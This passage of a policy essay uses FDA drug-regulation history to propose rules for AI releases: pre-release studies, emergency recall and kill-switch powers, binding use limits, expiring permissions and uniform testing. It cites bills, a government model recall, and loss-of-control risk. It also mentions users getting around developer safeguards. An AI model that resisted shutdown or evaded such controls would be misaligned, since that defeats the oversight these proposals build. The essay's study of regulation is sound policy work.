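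The drug record mostly supports Cato on this point. FDA's published two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines made it harder for the White House to press for less follow-up. But a formal procedure can take months, and an official who has to stop a dangerous model may not have that long. Congress could allow a temporary order in an emergency and require a full review soon afterward.

### Starting the follow-up study before release

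Cancer drugs given accelerated approval moved to full approval about twice as quickly when the confirmatory trial was already underway at the time of accelerated approval. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to decide which harms and benefits to track, start keeping the necessary records, give an outside evaluator access and set a date for publishing the results, all before general release.

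Starting early matters even though AI data arrive quickly, because a developer that gives everyone the new model at once loses its comparison group. It could keep one by choosing at random who gets the model first. This rule extrapolates from drug trials, but some existing proposals contain parts of it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer plan its experiments during training and continue safety measures after release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks no later than its release, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The bill would also create licensed outside verifiers.

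The strongest objection is that a study can start on time and still measure the wrong thing. The FDA required a study of eteplirsen that compared doses and might not have shown whether the drug worked. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. Early studies are therefore more useful for common failures than for the disasters that worry regulators most.

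### Settling removal powers in advance

FDA could end hydroxychloroquine's authorization in a day but needed 30 months to take Makena off the market, largely because the legal procedures were different. For AI, Congress would have to decide who can order a recall, what evidence they need, how a developer can appeal and what the developer must do to bring the model back.

Several proposals address part of this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which House members from both parties introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring such an order. The bill would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model and cut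 off its users, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

The bill would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from these systems, or about $1.4 million a day. For the smallest of them, a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its models would lose only about a third of its daily revenue, so keeping the model running while it argued might be cheaper.

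The main objection is that officials could abuse the power. After the Fable 5 order, Adam Thierer of R Street called it a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's framework offers ways to limit that danger. One option would let the agency act only by suing the developer, except in an imminent catastrophe. In that case, it could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

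A recall can also hurt people who depend on the model. Just Security reported that many allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut off their access. Unless the model itself was out of control, a recall order could let a few trusted users continue defensive work under supervision, as some patients could finish their course of hydroxychloroquine.

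### Limiting use to what the evidence covers

The FDA first approved aducanumab for every stage of Alzheimer's, though Biogen had tested it only in the early stages. A similar mistake with AI would be to test a model as a chatbot and then let it control a company's computer systems without supervision. A rule against this would require the developer to test each major new kind of use before allowing it.

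The deployment card in *Certified Safe* would make such limits legally binding, and AI Now's preference for regulating applications also supports binding limits. Developers already set some limits voluntarily. For example, OpenAI blocked advanced hacking tasks when it released GPT-6 Astra to the public.

In one respect, developers can enforce limits better than FDA can. FDA could not stop doctors from prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, but a developer can program its system to refuse a request or withhold a tool. These limits weaken when users find ways around the safeguards, and a developer can't enforce them once it publishes the model's weights.

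The strongest objection to making developers test every use is that people value general models for uses nobody planned, and they would lose much of that benefit. The rule is more practical if it covers only a few important steps, such as giving a model access to laboratory equipment or letting it act for days without human approval. This narrower rule is an inference from the drug record, and it would leave many ordinary failures to other laws.

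### Letting permission expire unless renewed

Accelerated approval, unlike emergency authorization, has no set end, so eteplirsen has stayed on sale for a decade without the required confirmatory evidence. If permission to offer an AI model expired after six months, the developer would have to show regularly that the model was still safe enough, and the regulator could remove it without having to win a dispute.

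This rule is an extrapolation from emergency authorization. The closest proposal is in Anthropic's framework, which would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. If a developer failed to publish one, a regulator could prevent it from releasing further models until it did. Existing models would normally stay in use.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal takes nearly the opposite approach. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the evaluators were most overworked, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. US drug law once had a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 act gave FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended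 this to 180 days in 1962.

The number of reviews is the biggest practical difficulty. Khan counts roughly five leading developers. If each offered four covered models and renewed them twice a year, the regulator would have to do 40 reviews annually, as many as CAISI had completed in total by May 2026. Renewal could become a formality, or users could lose a safe model because of a backlog. One solution would be to let permission lapse if the developer submitted its evidence late, but extend it briefly if the regulator was late.

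Some developers replace their models so often that expiry would seldom matter. It would matter most for older models that businesses have built into their products, and those models are also the hardest to remove.

### Applying one gate to all competitors

The FDA expected the same two months of follow-up from every COVID-19 vaccine maker, so none could get ahead by submitting less. A similar rule for AI would require the same tests and minimum observation period for all models of similar ability. Anthropic proposes this kind of equal treatment. It also wants regulators to be able to act if an outside evaluator didn't get enough time or access, which would help with the problem of tests that last only days.

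A minimum requirement for all developers reduces the cost of waiting. In the earlier example, a developer watched its model for 19 weeks when each week of delay cost $3 million, and for 30 weeks when it cost $1 million. If the other $2 million came from customers leaving for rivals, a common requirement could extend the watch from 19 weeks to 30, because the rivals would have to wait too. The requirement would not stop developers from racing to finish training first, and it would give little protection against a rival that had already met it.

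Congress has begun to consider mandatory checks before AI models are released. In September 2026, senators including John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own AI safety principles (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

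Any approval process needs a rule for which models it covers. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it quickly becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* points out that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times as large. A threshold based on ability would track risk more closely, but regulators would have to test a model before they knew whether the rule applied to it.

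R Street argues that licensing favors large companies, which can afford the paperwork and help to write the rules. Exempting small developers would reduce that problem only until one of them built a model capable enough to be covered. Khan warns that the tests could then add to the cost of entering the market. The government could pay for the tests, as it might for a drug trial that no company wants to fund.

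The most serious objection to requiring approval for AI releases is that one country's rules don't bind developers elsewhere. If American developers wait three months and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model first, users face the danger anyway and the American companies have lost customers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international coordination matters more for AI than for drugs. They cite one encouraging precedent from Europe, where drug regulators once demanded weaker evidence than the FDA but gradually moved toward its standards. But that took decades, and most drugs can't harm people in countries that refuse to approve them.
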